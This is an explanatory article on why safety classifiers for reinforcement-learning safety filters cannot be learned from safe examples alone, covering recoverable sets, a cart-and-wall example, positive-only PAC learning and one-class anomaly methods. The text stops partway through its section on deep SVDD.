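# Why a safety classifier cannot be learned from safe examples alone: one-class learning and the boundary of the safe set in reinforcement learning

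## A safety filter and a record that holds only safe behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a driving program, learns a task by acting and observing what follows. The agent's *state* is the set of numbers that describe its situation and matter for what happens next. The agent takes an *action*, moves to a new state, and receives a *reward*, a number that scores how well the task is going. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward. The step from a state and an action to the next state is a *transition*, and the law behind the transitions is called the *dynamics*. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial on machine learning for control systems, write the dynamics as xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ), where the next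 state depends on the present state x, the action u and a disturbance w, such as a gust of wind.

A cart rolling straight towards a wall is a simple example with all of these parts. Its state is two numbers, the distance d to the wall in metres and the speed v in metres per second. Its action is how hard to brake or accelerate. The transition follows basic physics, so after t seconds of braking at b m/s², the speed has dropped to v − bt and the distance to d − vt + ½bt². If the reward is for quick deliveries to a spot beside the wall, training will push the policy towards fast approaches and late braking.

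An agent that learns by trial and error will sometimes propose an action that ends in an accident. A *safety filter* is a check between the policy and the world. As Schoellig and colleagues describe it, the filter works independently of the policy, examining each proposed action and either letting it through or replacing it with a safer one. The power to replace actions matters because, as *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems that act in the physical world, points out, an alarm prevents nothing unless some component has the authority to intervene.

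The filter relies on a *classifier*, a function that takes a state, or a state together with an action, and labels it "safe" or "unsafe". An engineer who knows the dynamics can sometimes write this function down, but otherwise has to learn it from recorded examples. The usual way to train a classifier requires both safe and unsafe examples, and the records of a carefully run machine tend to contain only safe ones.

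### Why the records lack accidents

Driving has the best data on how rare unsafe events are. The largest study of everyday driving, SHRP 2, followed more than 3,500 participants over 34.5 million miles. According to *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024), its analysts verified about 7,000 near-crashes and about 2,000 crashes, from minor to major, or roughly one crash every 17,000 miles. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, reports 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for 2025 in *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. At that rate, a study the size of SHRP 2 would include fewer than one death on average. *The Case for Negative Data* (2025) notes that nuScenes, nuPlan and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which developers commonly use for driving software, contain only safe driving. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*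 (2022) gave the problem its name and found the same difficulty in medical diagnosis and aerospace.

Ordinary drivers also keep well away from the point where an accident becomes possible, so records of their driving contain little data even from situations well short of a crash. In the motorway recordings that *Highway traffic data* (2019) analyses, only 0.9% of vehicles braked at 1.5 m/s² or more. Fifteen vehicle tracks included braking harder than 4 m/s², and nobody braked close to the vehicle's limit. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that expert drivers rarely approach the boundary of a rule, so a model trained on their logs has little or no data on what happens near it.

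People step in when something starts to go wrong. In *Mulligan* (2026), a method for collecting training data while robots work, an operator watched every episode and took over when the policy failed. The policies began with low success rates, but with the operator's help the robots completed 98% of 1,009 episodes on three real tasks. The failures were minor, such as knocking an object off a table. Still, a weak policy can leave a record with almost no failures because the operator interrupts its mistakes.

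The remaining option is to cause failures on purpose. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, observe that this is often ruled out for robots because it would endanger the machine and whatever is around it. A team that could do it safely would still have to think of all the ways the robot might fail, and even a simple task can have several. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe a robot that had to put a square onto a peg. A single trained policy failed in six distinct ways: the square slipped out of the gripper early or late, landed on the peg at one of three different tilts, or never left the table.

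### Two meanings of "safe"

A state can be called safe because no accident is happening in it, or because an accident is still avoidable. Most of the later difficulties come from this distinction. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2021) illustrates it with two cars heading for a pedestrian. Neither has hit anyone yet. One can still slow down in time, but the other is so close and so fast that it will hit the pedestrian even if it brakes at once.

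Thomas and colleagues define two kinds of state. A *failure state* is an accident, such as a collision. An *unrecoverable state* is not a failure state, but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to one. The second car is in an unrecoverable state. Such states are common enough to complicate the testing of driving software. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) inserts an obstacle into a vehicle's path and measures whether a driving model reacts. With a look-ahead of half a second, braking at a constant rate of up to 8 m/s² could not have prevented the collision in 22% of the samples from one of its two datasets and 28% from the other. Swerving might have prevented some of these collisions, but the criterion considers only braking. At longer look-ahead times, braking could have prevented the collision in every sample.

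What a filter has to protect is therefore the *recoverable set*: all states from which some policy avoids failure for ever. If F stands for the failure states, then

S* = { s : some policy, starting from s, never enters F }.

*Safe Value Functions* (2021) calls the recoverable set the "viability kernel" and describes it as the largest safe set. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "largest feasible set". From every state inside the recoverable set, at least one action leads to another state inside it. No action leads from a state outside the set back in, because a state with such an action would itself be recoverable.

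The same distinction applies to actions. In *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) define a state-action pair as viable if the next state lies in the recoverable set, and they show that a policy is safe exactly when it uses only viable pairs. Some actions available in a recoverable state can therefore lead out of the recoverable set, and an ideal filter blocks those actions but allows the state.

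The two meanings differ in who can supply the labels. An engineer can usually list the failure states, since deciding what counts as an accident is part of specifying the task. Thomas and colleagues do not ask the engineer for the unrecoverable states, because finding them requires knowledge of the dynamics, such as how well the brakes work and how slippery the floor is.

Records also mix the two meanings of "safe". Xue and colleagues describe a robot that someone stops each time it nears an obstacle. The last state before the stop contains no collision, so it is logged as safe, although the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle a moment later. A classifier trained on this log learns to label an unrecoverable state as safe. The cart example below avoids this complication because every state in its record is recoverable by a wide margin. That record is better than most real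 ones, but learning a classifier from safe states alone is still a problem.

### The cart and the wall

Suppose the cart can brake at 4 m/s² and no harder. Stopping from speed v at a constant rate b takes v²/(2b) metres, so at full braking the cart needs v²/8 metres. It can avoid the wall exactly when that distance is no longer than d:

v² ≤ 8d.

This inequality defines the cart's recoverable set, where a cart that stops just as it touches the wall counts as not having hit it. The set sustains itself in the way described above, because each metre of full braking reduces both v² and 8d by 8. A cart that starts within the limit and brakes fully therefore stays within it until it stops.

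The record comes from a careful driver who never lets the cart reach a state where stopping would require braking harder than 2 m/s², so every recorded state satisfies v² ≤ 4d. A driver who uses half the available braking is realistic. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) quotes values from earlier work of 3 m/s² for ordinary braking on a city ring road and 6 to 6.5 m/s² in emergencies.

Xue and colleagues distinguish the feasible set of a particular policy, the states from which that policy stays out of trouble, from the largest feasible set, the states from which at least one policy could. The filter needs the largest feasible set, but the record reflects only that of the policy that produced it. For a driver who always brakes at 2 m/s², the policy's feasible set is v² ≤ 4d, while the largest feasible set is v² ≤ 8d.

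At 10 metres from the wall, the driver stays below about 6.3 m/s, while the true limit is about 8.9 m/s. The filter could use one of three rules, each of which accepts a state when its inequality holds.

| Rule | Highest speed accepted at 10 m | Distance needed to stop from that speed | Recorded states rejected | Actual errors at 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v² ≤ 4d | 6.3 m/s | 5 m | none | rejects recoverable speeds from 6.3 to 8.9 m/s |
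| v² ≤ 8d | 8.9 m/s | 10 m | none | none |
| v² ≤ 16d | 12.6 m/s | 20 m | none | accepts unrecoverable speeds from 8.9 to 12.6 m/s |

All three rules fit the record perfectly. The third accepts a cart that is 10 metres from the wall and moving at 12 m/s. That cart needs 18 metres to stop, so even with the brakes fully on, it hits the wall after one second at 8 m/s.

More data of the same kind would not help. Another year with the same driver would add thousands of states below the line v² = 4d and none above it, and the three rules disagree only above it. According to Li and colleagues, a learned value function, which scores how good a state is, needs examples from both sides of a decision boundary to place it. Every example in this record is on the safe side of the true boundary, v² = 8d, and even the fastest recorded states lie well inside it. Which rule is right depends on the brakes,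 and the driver never used more than half of their capacity. We could identify the middle rule as the right one if we knew that capacity or had some other way to predict where an action leads, but not from a list of safe states alone. Learning theory has a general form of this result.

### Misses and false alarms

A filter can be wrong in two ways. A *miss* is an unsafe case that it accepts, and a *false alarm* is a safe case that it rejects. The rule v² ≤ 16d produces misses and the rule v² ≤ 4d produces false alarms. (The usual terms "false positive" and "false negative" are a trap here, because learning theory tends to call the safe examples positive, while Römer and colleagues, like most people who build detectors, call the failures positive.)

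A miss is worse than a false alarm, because a miss can put the cart into the wall, whereas a false alarm makes it slow down unnecessarily. False alarms still matter, since a machine hardly works if its filter rejects most of what the policy proposes. They also occur in filters that don't need to learn anything. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three designs on a simple simulated vehicle that must steer around a disc, with the dynamics fully known. Two of the designs commit the vehicle to an evasive manoeuvre almost at once, so they reject many states from which it could have carried on and turned away later.

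A filter's false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases it rejects, and its miss rate is the share of unsafe cases it accepts. To estimate the false-alarm rate, one can hold some safe examples out of training and count how many the finished filter rejects. If it rejects 12 out of 1,000, the rate is about 1.2%. Estimating the miss rate in the same way requires unsafe examples, and a safe-only record has none. A filter that accepts every state would have a measured false-alarm rate of zero, and this record would not reveal that it misses every unsafe case.

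Published guarantees are one-sided in the same way. Römer and colleagues built a detector that raises an alarm when a robot policy seems about to fail, and they set its thresholds using only successful runs. They prove that the probability of an alarm during a new successful run is at most δ, a number the user chooses. They state that this result is about recognising successes, and that a matching guarantee for failures would require failure data. Xu and colleagues' guarantee also covers only false alarms.

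Measuring the miss rate requires examples of failure. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) used 19 successful runs to set the alarm threshold for each task. Testing the alarms took 320 failed runs, some in simulation and some on real robots, and another 80 successful ones.

Even the false-alarm rate has limited use, because it is measured only on the states in the record. The rule v² ≤ 4d never rejects anything the careful driver did, so its measured rate is zero. But if a learned policy approaches the wall at 8 m/s from 10 metres away, the same filter will intervene every time, although the cart could stop with 2 metres to spare. Similarly, the bound of Römer and colleagues applies to new successful runs drawn from the same distribution as the runs used to set the thresholds. That condition can fail while an agent is still learning,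 because changes to its policy also change the states it visits.

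## Why safe examples alone do not determine the classifier

The most direct way to use the careful driver's record is to train an ordinary classifier on it. The classifier takes a state x and outputs p(x), an estimate of the probability that the state is safe, and the filter accepts the state when p(x) is above one half. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters to minimise a *loss*, usually the cross-entropy. With yᵢ = 1 for a safe example and yᵢ = 0 for an unsafe one, the cross-entropy over n examples is

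L = −(1/n) Σ [ yᵢ log p(xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p(xᵢ)) ].

Only the second term penalises a high output, and it counts only unsafe examples. If every label in the record is "safe", that term disappears:

L = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ).

This loss reaches its minimum, zero, when p equals 1 at every recorded state, so a classifier that outputs 1 for every possible state minimizes it. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025) point out in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* that the rule that accepts everything is always consistent with data of this kind, however many errors it makes on other states.

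Engineers usually add *regularisation*, a penalty on large parameters or complicated functions. It helps a classifier generalise from its examples but contains no information about which inputs are unsafe. The penalty also tends to favour the classifier that accepts everything, because a constant function is about as simple as a function can be.

The cart shows this in a few lines. Let the classifier compute a score z = αd + βv + γ from distance and speed, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and add the penalty (λ/2)(α² + β² + γ²) to the loss. At the minimum all three derivatives are zero, which gives

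λα = (1/n) Σ (1 − pᵢ) dᵢ,  λβ = (1/n) Σ (1 − pᵢ) vᵢ,  λγ = (1/n) Σ (1 − pᵢ).

Recorded distances and speeds are positive and every pᵢ is below 1, so α, β and γ are all positive. The score is then positive for every distance and speed, so the classifier accepts every state, including the cart that is 10 metres from the wall and moving at 12 m/s. Because β is positive, that cart gets a higher score than it would at 6 m/s. If the engineer first subtracts the averages from the data, as is common, α and β are zero and every state gets the same positive score.

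A different penalty could favour rules that accept few states, and training would then produce a boundary. But the position of that boundary would depend on the penalty, and one-class methods differ mainly in which penalty they choose.

### Learning from safe examples as a formal problem

The failure above might be specific to one training method. To find out whether any method could do better, we need a definition of success that applies to all of them. The standard one is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984).

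A *hypothesis class* H is the set of rules under consideration, such as all rules of the form v² ≤ cd with c > 0. One rule in H, h*, is the true one. The learner, which can be any algorithm, receives n states drawn independently from an unknown distribution D, along with their true labels, and outputs a rule ĥ. Its error is the probability that ĥ and h* disagree on a new state from D. The class is PAC learnable if, for every ε and δ above zero, some sample size n guarantees an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The same n must work for every D and every h* in H.

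When the training data includes both safe and unsafe examples, a class of rules is learnable exactly when its *VC dimension* is finite. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Half-planes, which accept everything on one side of a straight line, have VC dimension 3. They can label the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but they cannot label any set of four points in all sixteen ways.

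In the positive-only version, which Balas Natarajan formalised in 1987, the learner receives samples only from the safe part of D. The error still covers all of D:

error = P(state is unsafe and ĥ accepts it) + P(state is safe and ĥ rejects it).

The first term measures misses and the second measures false alarms. The samples give direct information only about false alarms, so any control over misses must come from knowledge of H or D.

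Valiant's original model was already close to this. The learner received typical positive examples, sometimes with an oracle that could label a given case as positive or negative, and its rule could never accept a negative case. For one class of logical formulas, the positive examples were enough without the oracle. Lee and colleagues also quote Valiant's remark from the same year that it may be reasonable to discuss how the attributes of elephants are distributed, but less so for non-elephants. Unsafe states raise the same difficulty because their frequencies depend on the policy being run.

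### The closure rule

A simple method can learn some classes from safe examples alone. It accepts a new state only if every rule in H that accepts all the recorded states also accepts the new one. The accepted set is the intersection of those rules, and learning theorists call it the *closure* of the sample.

If the true rule is in H, the closure rule never produces a miss. The true rule accepts every recorded state, so it is one of the rules in the intersection and therefore accepts every state that the closure accepts. This holds for any sample size, even a single example.

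The closure can reject safe cases, but in favourable classes these false alarms become rare as the record grows. Suppose the safe values of some quantity form an interval. The closure is then the interval from the smallest recorded value to the largest, and it wrongly rejects only the safe values in the gaps at the two ends. Let a strip at the lower end of the true interval hold a share ε/2 of the safe cases. The gap there can be wider than the strip only if all n samples fell outside the strip, which has probability (1 − ε/2)ⁿ, or at most e^(−nε/2). The same bound holds at the upper end, so the false-alarm rate exceeds ε with probability at most 2e^(−nε/2). For a false-alarm rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, 148 safe examples are enough. If the safe set is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, the closure is the smallest such rectangle around the data. Applying the same argument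 to its four sides gives 351 examples for the same guarantee.

Intervals and boxes work because they are *intersection-closed*, meaning that the closure of any sample that fits the class is itself a rule in the class. *Learning Nested Differences of Intersection-Closed Concept Classes* (Helmbold, Sloan and Warmuth, 1990) lists further examples, including initial segments of a line and subspaces of a vector space.

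For the cart, let H contain every rule v² ≤ cd. The closure is the rule with the smallest c that fits the record. With enough data from the careful driver, this is v² ≤ 4d, the most cautious of the three rules compared earlier. The bound above assumes that the record samples the whole safe part of D in proportion to each state's probability under D. A careful driver's record does not do that if D describes the states that a faster policy visits, so the rule's false alarms need not become rare as the record grows.

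The guarantee of no misses also requires H to contain the cart's true recoverable set. Suppose the engineer chooses boxes in distance and speed, and the record covers distances up to 20 metres. The driver reaches about 8.9 m/s at the far end, so the smallest box accepts any speed up to 8.9 m/s at any recorded distance. It accepts a cart 2 metres from the wall at 8 m/s, which needs 8 metres to stop and hits the wall at 6.9 m/s with the brakes fully on. The guarantee does not apply here because the recoverable set is not a box. If H contained every possible set of states, it would be sure to contain the recoverable set, but the closure would then be just the recorded states, and the filter would reject every state not in the record.

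### A thousand points on a circle

Half-planes are a small and simple class, but they cannot be learned from safe examples alone. If 1,000 points are spaced evenly around a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the other 999, so for each point some half-plane rejects it and accepts the rest. Suppose exactly one point is unsafe, and the learner is not told which. The unsafe point has probability one half, and the 999 safe points share the other half equally.

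After 100 safe samples, at least 900 points remain unseen, and one of these is the unsafe point. The samples would have been equally likely whichever unseen point was unsafe, so they give no clue to its identity. Suppose someone picked the unsafe point uniformly at random beforehand. If m points remain unseen and the learner rejects r of them, its expected error is at least

½ (1 − r/m) + r (1 − 1/m) / 1998.

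The first part is the chance that the unsafe point is among those the learner accepts, multiplied by that point's probability. The second is the error from rejecting safe points, each of which has probability 1/1998. With 900 points unseen, the expected error falls steadily from 0.5 when the learner accepts them all to about 0.45 when it rejects them all, and no other treatment of the unseen points gets it lower. If more points are unseen, the minimum is higher.

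The closure rule accepts only points in the closure of the sample, which for half-planes is the *convex hull*, the region inside a rubber band stretched around the recorded points. Every unseen point on the circle lies outside the hull, so the rule rejects them all. It never accepts the unsafe point, but it rejects about 90% of the safe ones.

A single unsafe example would determine the classifier, because it identifies the point to reject. A learner with ordinary labelled samples from D would almost certainly get one within ten draws, since the chance that all ten miss the unsafe point is 1 in 1,024.

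A much longer safe record would also work here. After 5,000 safe samples, only about seven safe points would remain unseen, and a learner that rejected every unseen point would make few errors. But 5,000 samples would cover only a small fraction of a circle of a million points. PAC learning requires one sample size that works for every distribution, and for any proposed size there is a circle for which it is too small. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea in a general proof. The proof puts half the probability on one point outside the closure and spreads the rest over the sample, so the learner receives the same data whichever outside point is chosen.

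A reinforcement-learning policy can come close to putting half of the probability on one unsafe point, because it may repeatedly propose the same high-reward action. If the cart's reward favours late braking, the policy could propose the same dangerous approach to the filter in every delivery, even though the careful driver's record never contains it.

A more flexible classifier has the same problem. Neural networks can represent half-planes along with many other rules, so a learner that succeeded for every rule in this larger class would also succeed for half-planes. No learner can do that from safe examples alone, so none succeeds for the larger class either.

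### Which classes are learnable

Mihály Geréb-Graus showed in a 1989 doctoral thesis that H is learnable from safe examples alone if and only if H∩, the class of all finite intersections of rules in H, has finite VC dimension. When it does, the closure rule learns H.

Intersections of half-planes include all convex polygons. For any set of points on a circle, a polygon with corners at a chosen subset contains that subset and excludes the rest. Every labeling of any number of points on a circle can therefore be produced by a convex polygon, so the VC dimension of convex polygons is infinite.

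| Class H | Closure of a safe sample | VC dimension of H | VC dimension of H∩ | Learnable from safe examples alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | smallest to largest value | 2 | 2 | yes |
| Boxes in the plane | smallest box around the sample | 4 | 4 | yes |
| Half-planes | convex hull | 3 | infinite | no |
| Unions of two intervals | the recorded values only | 4 | infinite | no |

The last row corresponds to a familiar engineering problem, in which a motor runs safely at all speeds except in one narrow band, where it vibrates dangerously. The safe speeds form two intervals with a gap between them. A record of safe running also has small gaps between the recorded speeds, and the dangerous band could lie in any of them. Kouridakis, Kalavasis and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Regression with Unknown Truncation Beyond Gaussian Features*, cite this impossibility as an obstacle to the statistical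 task of working out which values a data set has left out.

Lee and colleagues prove a strong form of the negative result. If the VC dimension of k-fold intersections grows without limit as k increases, then for every algorithm and every sample size there is a true rule and a distribution for which the algorithm's error exceeds a fixed constant with probability at least one half. This holds even when at least half of all cases are safe, so a shortage of safe cases does not explain the failure.

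Some early theorems concern a stricter task, in which the learner must never produce a miss. Helmbold and colleagues report that Natarajan showed that, for finite sets of possible cases, a class is learnable in this sense exactly when it is intersection-closed and its VC dimension grows slowly enough with the size of the problem. Natarajan's learners had to output a rule from the class itself. Shvaytser (1990), in *A Necessary Condition for Learning from Positive Examples*, and later Jyrki Kivinen studied learners that may output rules outside the class.

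Denis (1998), in *PAC Learning from Positive Statistical Queries*, concluded that learning from positive examples requires extra information about the underlying distribution. Denis supplied this information as unlabelled examples, which show which cases occur but not which of them are safe.

### What a reference measure adds

Denis's unlabelled examples come from D itself, and for a safety filter that means from the states the policy will actually visit. Lee and colleagues ask for something weaker. Their learner receives safe examples together with unlabelled samples from a *reference measure* R, a background distribution that may differ from D. They require D to be *smooth* with respect to R, which means that there are known constants σ, between 0 and 1, and q ≥ 1 such that

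D(S) ≤ (1/σ) · R(S)^(1/q)  for every set of states S.

Any region with non-negligible probability under D must therefore have some probability under R, but R may also cover regions that never occur under D. For example, if half of the reference samples come from D and the other half from an irrelevant source, the condition holds with σ = ½ and q = 1.

Under this condition, every class with finite VC dimension becomes learnable, including half-planes. If V is the VC dimension of H, the number of samples that the learner needs from the safe examples and from R is, up to logarithmic factors,

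n ≈ (V + log(1/δ)) / (εσ)^(2q).

The method starts from an existing heuristic, which considers the rules that accept all or nearly all of the safe examples and chooses the one that accepts the fewest reference samples. One round is not always enough, because R may put most of its weight on regions that do not matter under D. The algorithm therefore discards the reference samples it has rejected, solves the problem again with the rest, and repeats this many times. A state passes only if the rules from all rounds accept it. The result resembles the closure rule, but it removes states only where the reference samples justify doing so.

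The quality of the reference measure makes a large difference on the circle. If half of the reference samples come from D, the unsafe point appears about 25 times in 100 reference samples but never among the safe examples, which is strong evidence that it is unsafe. If R instead gives all 1,000 points equal weight, the unsafe point has probability 0.001 under R but 0.5 under D, so with q = 1 the constant σ can be at most 0.002. For an error of ε = 0.1, the factor 1/(εσ)² in the bound is then at least 25 million.

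For the cart, an engineer could generate reference states by computer, spread evenly over all distances and speeds, without causing an accident or labelling anything. The theorem would then apply if the policy did not concentrate so heavily on a small dangerous region that σ became tiny, and if the safe examples came from D restricted to its safe part. The careful driver's record fails the second condition whenever the new policy drives faster. The rule v² ≤ 4d accepts the whole record and fewer reference states than any looser rule of that form, so the method would choose it and the false alarms would remain.

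The theorem concerns the number of samples needed, not the computation time. Lee and colleagues also give an algorithm with a bound on its running time, but it requires further assumptions about the class, and the time typically grows exponentially as ε shrinks. Kouridakis and colleagues found a much faster method for unions of intervals on a line under a smoothness condition. This method makes the motor problem tractable once suitable reference samples are available.

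### Learners that must stay within the class

A learner is *proper* if it always outputs a rule from H, and *improper* if it may output something else. A proper learner for half-planes must return a half-plane, so it cannot use the convex hull. When the training data has both safe and unsafe labels, requiring the learner to be proper does not change which classes are learnable.

A safety filter seldom has to obey the restriction to proper learning, since a program can check several rules and accept a state only when all of them accept it. The results on proper learning are therefore mainly of theoretical interest. The impossibility result for half-planes and the smoothness condition matter more in practice because they concern what any filter can achieve with the available data.

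Lee and colleagues use an example on a line to show that proper learning can fail even under smoothness. In one case, states are uniform between −2 and 1, and the safe ones are those at or above −1. In the other, states are uniform between −1 and 2, and the safe ones are those at or below 1. The safe examples are uniform between −1 and 1 in both cases. A reference measure uniform between −2 and 2 satisfies the smoothness condition in both, so it does not help the learner distinguish them. A proper learner must output a half-line, so its error is at least one third in one of the two cases. An improper learner can accept the interval from −1 to 1, which is correct in both.

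Without a reference measure, three points are enough to show a difference between proper and improper learners. Ben-David and colleagues consider a class of two rules, {0, 1} and {0, 2}. If every safe example is 0, an improper learner can accept 0 alone. A proper learner must choose one of the two rules, so it also accepts either 1 or 2, and that extra point may be unsafe and carry half of the probability.

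Natarajan conjectured that a proper learner needs an intersection-closed class even if it is allowed occasional misses. Ben-David and colleagues refuted this in June 2026. Their counterexample is a class containing the rules {1}, {2}, and {1, 2, i} for every whole number i ≥ 3. If the record contains only 1s and 2s, the closure is {1, 2}, which is not in the class. The learner can instead pick i at random from N candidates and output {1, 2, i}. The extra point may well be unsafe, but any particular unsafe point enters the rule with probability at most 1/N. The expected probability of a miss is then at most 1/N, which the learner can make arbitrarily small by increasing N.

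The same idea gives the general criterion. A class is properly learnable from safe examples if and only if it has finite VC dimension and *uniform exterior separability*. The second condition means that for every η > 0 there is a number M such that every sample that fits the class has a list of M rules that all accept the whole sample, while at most a fraction η of them accept any given point outside the closure. The learner picks a rule from the list at random.

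The random choice is essential for some classes. For others, whether a deterministic proper learner exists can depend on the axioms of mathematics. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra proved this in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (November 2026). For a certain class of VC dimension two, the existence of a deterministic proper learner can be neither proved nor refuted from ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, if those axioms are consistent. The existence of a randomised proper learner for the same class can be proved from ZFC.

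For every point, the class contains a rule that accepts only that point. It also contains rules that accept a very large infinite set A plus one extra point, called a marker, from an infinite list. If the safe examples are spread over A, the learner must choose a marker without any evidence about which one is safe. A deterministic learner can vary its choice only through chance differences between samples. When A is large enough, a theorem of Paul Erdős and Richard Rado guarantees that A has a subset on which the learner gives the same kind of answer for every sample without repeated points. Either it always accepts the same marker, which may be unsafe, or it always accepts a single point and rejects nearly everything safe. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra credit OpenAI's GPT-6-Pro with suggesting the use of this theorem.

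The sets involved are far larger than any in engineering, because a computer stores a state as a finite string of digits and so has only countably many possible states. On countable domains, deterministic proper learning has an exact criterion that is provable in ZFC. It includes the requirements for randomised learners and adds that the closure of any single point must be a rule in the class.

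## One-class methods and what they assume in place of unsafe examples

One-class methods fit a decision rule to safe examples and replace the missing unsafe ones with an assumption about where they would lie. Most come from anomaly detection, which engineers use to detect machine faults, payment fraud and network intrusions. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) describes a *concentration assumption* behind much of the field, that normal cases occupy a small part of the space of possible cases while abnormal ones may turn up anywhere in it.

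A one-class method takes a list of numbers x that describes a state and uses a record of safe states to compute a score s(x), which is higher for states that resemble the record less. The engineer chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate α and sets a threshold τ so that a fraction α of held-out safe states score above it. For example, with α = 1% and 1,000 held-out states, the engineer sets τ just below the ten highest scores. The method then rejects any new state that scores above τ.

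Many different sets of states would keep 99% of the safe cases. The usual choice is the one with the smallest volume:

C = the smallest set with P(C) ≥ 1 − α,

where P is the distribution of safe states. If unsafe states lie evenly over the whole space, a smaller accepted set lets fewer of them through. If they lie somewhere in particular, its volume says little about the miss rate.

| Method | Score of a state x | Threshold | Assumed location of unsafe states |
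|---|---|---|---|
| Density | minus the log of the estimated density at x | quantile of safe scores | where recorded states are sparse |
| Nearest neighbour | distance to the k-th nearest recorded state | quantile of safe scores | far from the record in the chosen units |
| One-class support vector machine | low weighted similarity to the record | set in training through ν | where similarity to the record is low |
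| Enclosing sphere | distance from a centre | radius, set through ν | outside the smallest ball around the data |
| Reconstruction | error after compressing and restoring x | quantile of safe scores | off the surface on which the record lies |

### Density and distance

A *kernel density estimate* places a small bump on every recorded state and averages the bumps:

p̂(x) = (1/n) Σ K(x − xᵢ).

Kernel density estimation places a bump of probability on each recorded safe state and averages the bumps to get a density estimate p̂(x). The score of a state x is −log p̂(x). The engineer chooses the width of the bumps. Narrow bumps confine the accepted set to small regions around the recorded states, and widening them extends the set further out. The number of examples needed for a fixed accuracy grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

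Nearest-neighbour methods use the distance r from x to its k-th nearest recorded state instead of a density. This distance also gives a density estimate, k/(nV), where n is the number of recorded states and V is the volume of a ball of radius r, so a large distance means a low estimated density.

This score does not measure whether the cart can stop in time. Suppose the careful driver's record fills the region v² ≤ 4d, and the method measures straight-line distance between states, with position in metres and speed in metres per second. A cart 10 metres from the wall at 8 m/s lies about 1.6 units from the nearest recorded state, and it can stop with 2 metres to spare. A cart 1 metre from the wall at 3.5 m/s lies only 1.1 units away, but it needs 1.5 metres to stop. Any threshold that accepts the first cart also accepts the second. Ruff and colleagues advise rescaling all features to similar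 ranges before computing distances. If the record extends to 20 metres from the wall, the second cart is still closer to the recorded states after rescaling.

### The one-class support vector machine

Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, set out to find a simple region that a new safe example falls outside with at most a chosen probability ν. Their method avoids estimating the full density. It uses a *kernel*, a measure of similarity such as

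k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²),

which is 1 for identical states and close to 0 for distant ones. Each kernel corresponds to a map φ into a space of many dimensions, where the similarity of two states is the inner product of φ(x) and φ(x′). In that space, the method looks for a flat boundary that separates the record from the origin:

minimise ½‖w‖² − b + (1/(νn)) Σ ξᵢ
subject to ⟨w, φ(xᵢ)⟩ ≥ b − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

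The filter accepts x when ⟨w, φ(x)⟩ ≥ b. The first two terms push the boundary away from the origin, and ξᵢ measures how far a recorded state falls on the wrong side. The origin takes the place of the unsafe class. A state unlike anything in the record has near-zero similarity to every example, so it falls on the origin's side of the boundary.

The effect of ν can be seen by changing b slightly. Lowering b by a small ε adds ε to the objective and subtracts ε/(νn) for each recorded state outside the boundary. If more than νn states were outside, lowering b would reduce the objective, so at the optimum at most νn are outside. The same argument applied to raising b shows that at least νn states lie outside or exactly on the boundary. With 1,000 examples and ν = 0.05, at most 50 safe states are left outside. The parameter therefore approximates the false-alarm rate and is unrelated to how many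 unsafe states the filter will encounter.

The kernel width γ also needs a value. In a worked example on thyroid disease, Ruff and colleagues used 3,772 records with six measurements each, of which 93 were abnormal. They set ν to 0.15, a little above the roughly 12% of people at risk. They tried eleven values of γ and kept the one that best separated normal from abnormal cases in a validation set with nine labelled abnormal cases. An engineer with only safe examples has no such cases and must choose γ another way.

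### The enclosing sphere

*Support vector data description* (SVDD) encloses the record in a small ball with centre c and radius R:

minimise R² + (1/(νn)) Σ ξᵢ
subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

With the kernel above, it gives the same decision rule as the one-class support vector machine. Its objective makes the assumption about unsafe states easier to see. An ordinary classifier would pay a penalty for each unsafe example inside the ball, say R² − ‖x − c‖². Ruff and colleagues calculate what this penalty would be on average if unsafe states were uniform over a bounded space X:

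E[max(0, R² − ‖x − c‖²)] ≤ R² · vol(ball)/vol(X) ≤ R².

The R² in the objective is thus an upper bound on the cost of misses for imaginary unsafe examples scattered evenly over X.

How well this assumption works depends on the task. Ruff and colleagues tested SVDD on photographs of manufactured goods and measured the probability that a defective item gets a higher anomaly score than a good one, which is 50% for random guessing. The probability was 96.1% for toothbrushes but 8.6% for screws, so SVDD usually rated a defective screw as more normal than a good one.

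*Deep SVDD* replaces φ with a neural network and trains it to bring the recorded states close to c:

minimise (1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + regularisation.

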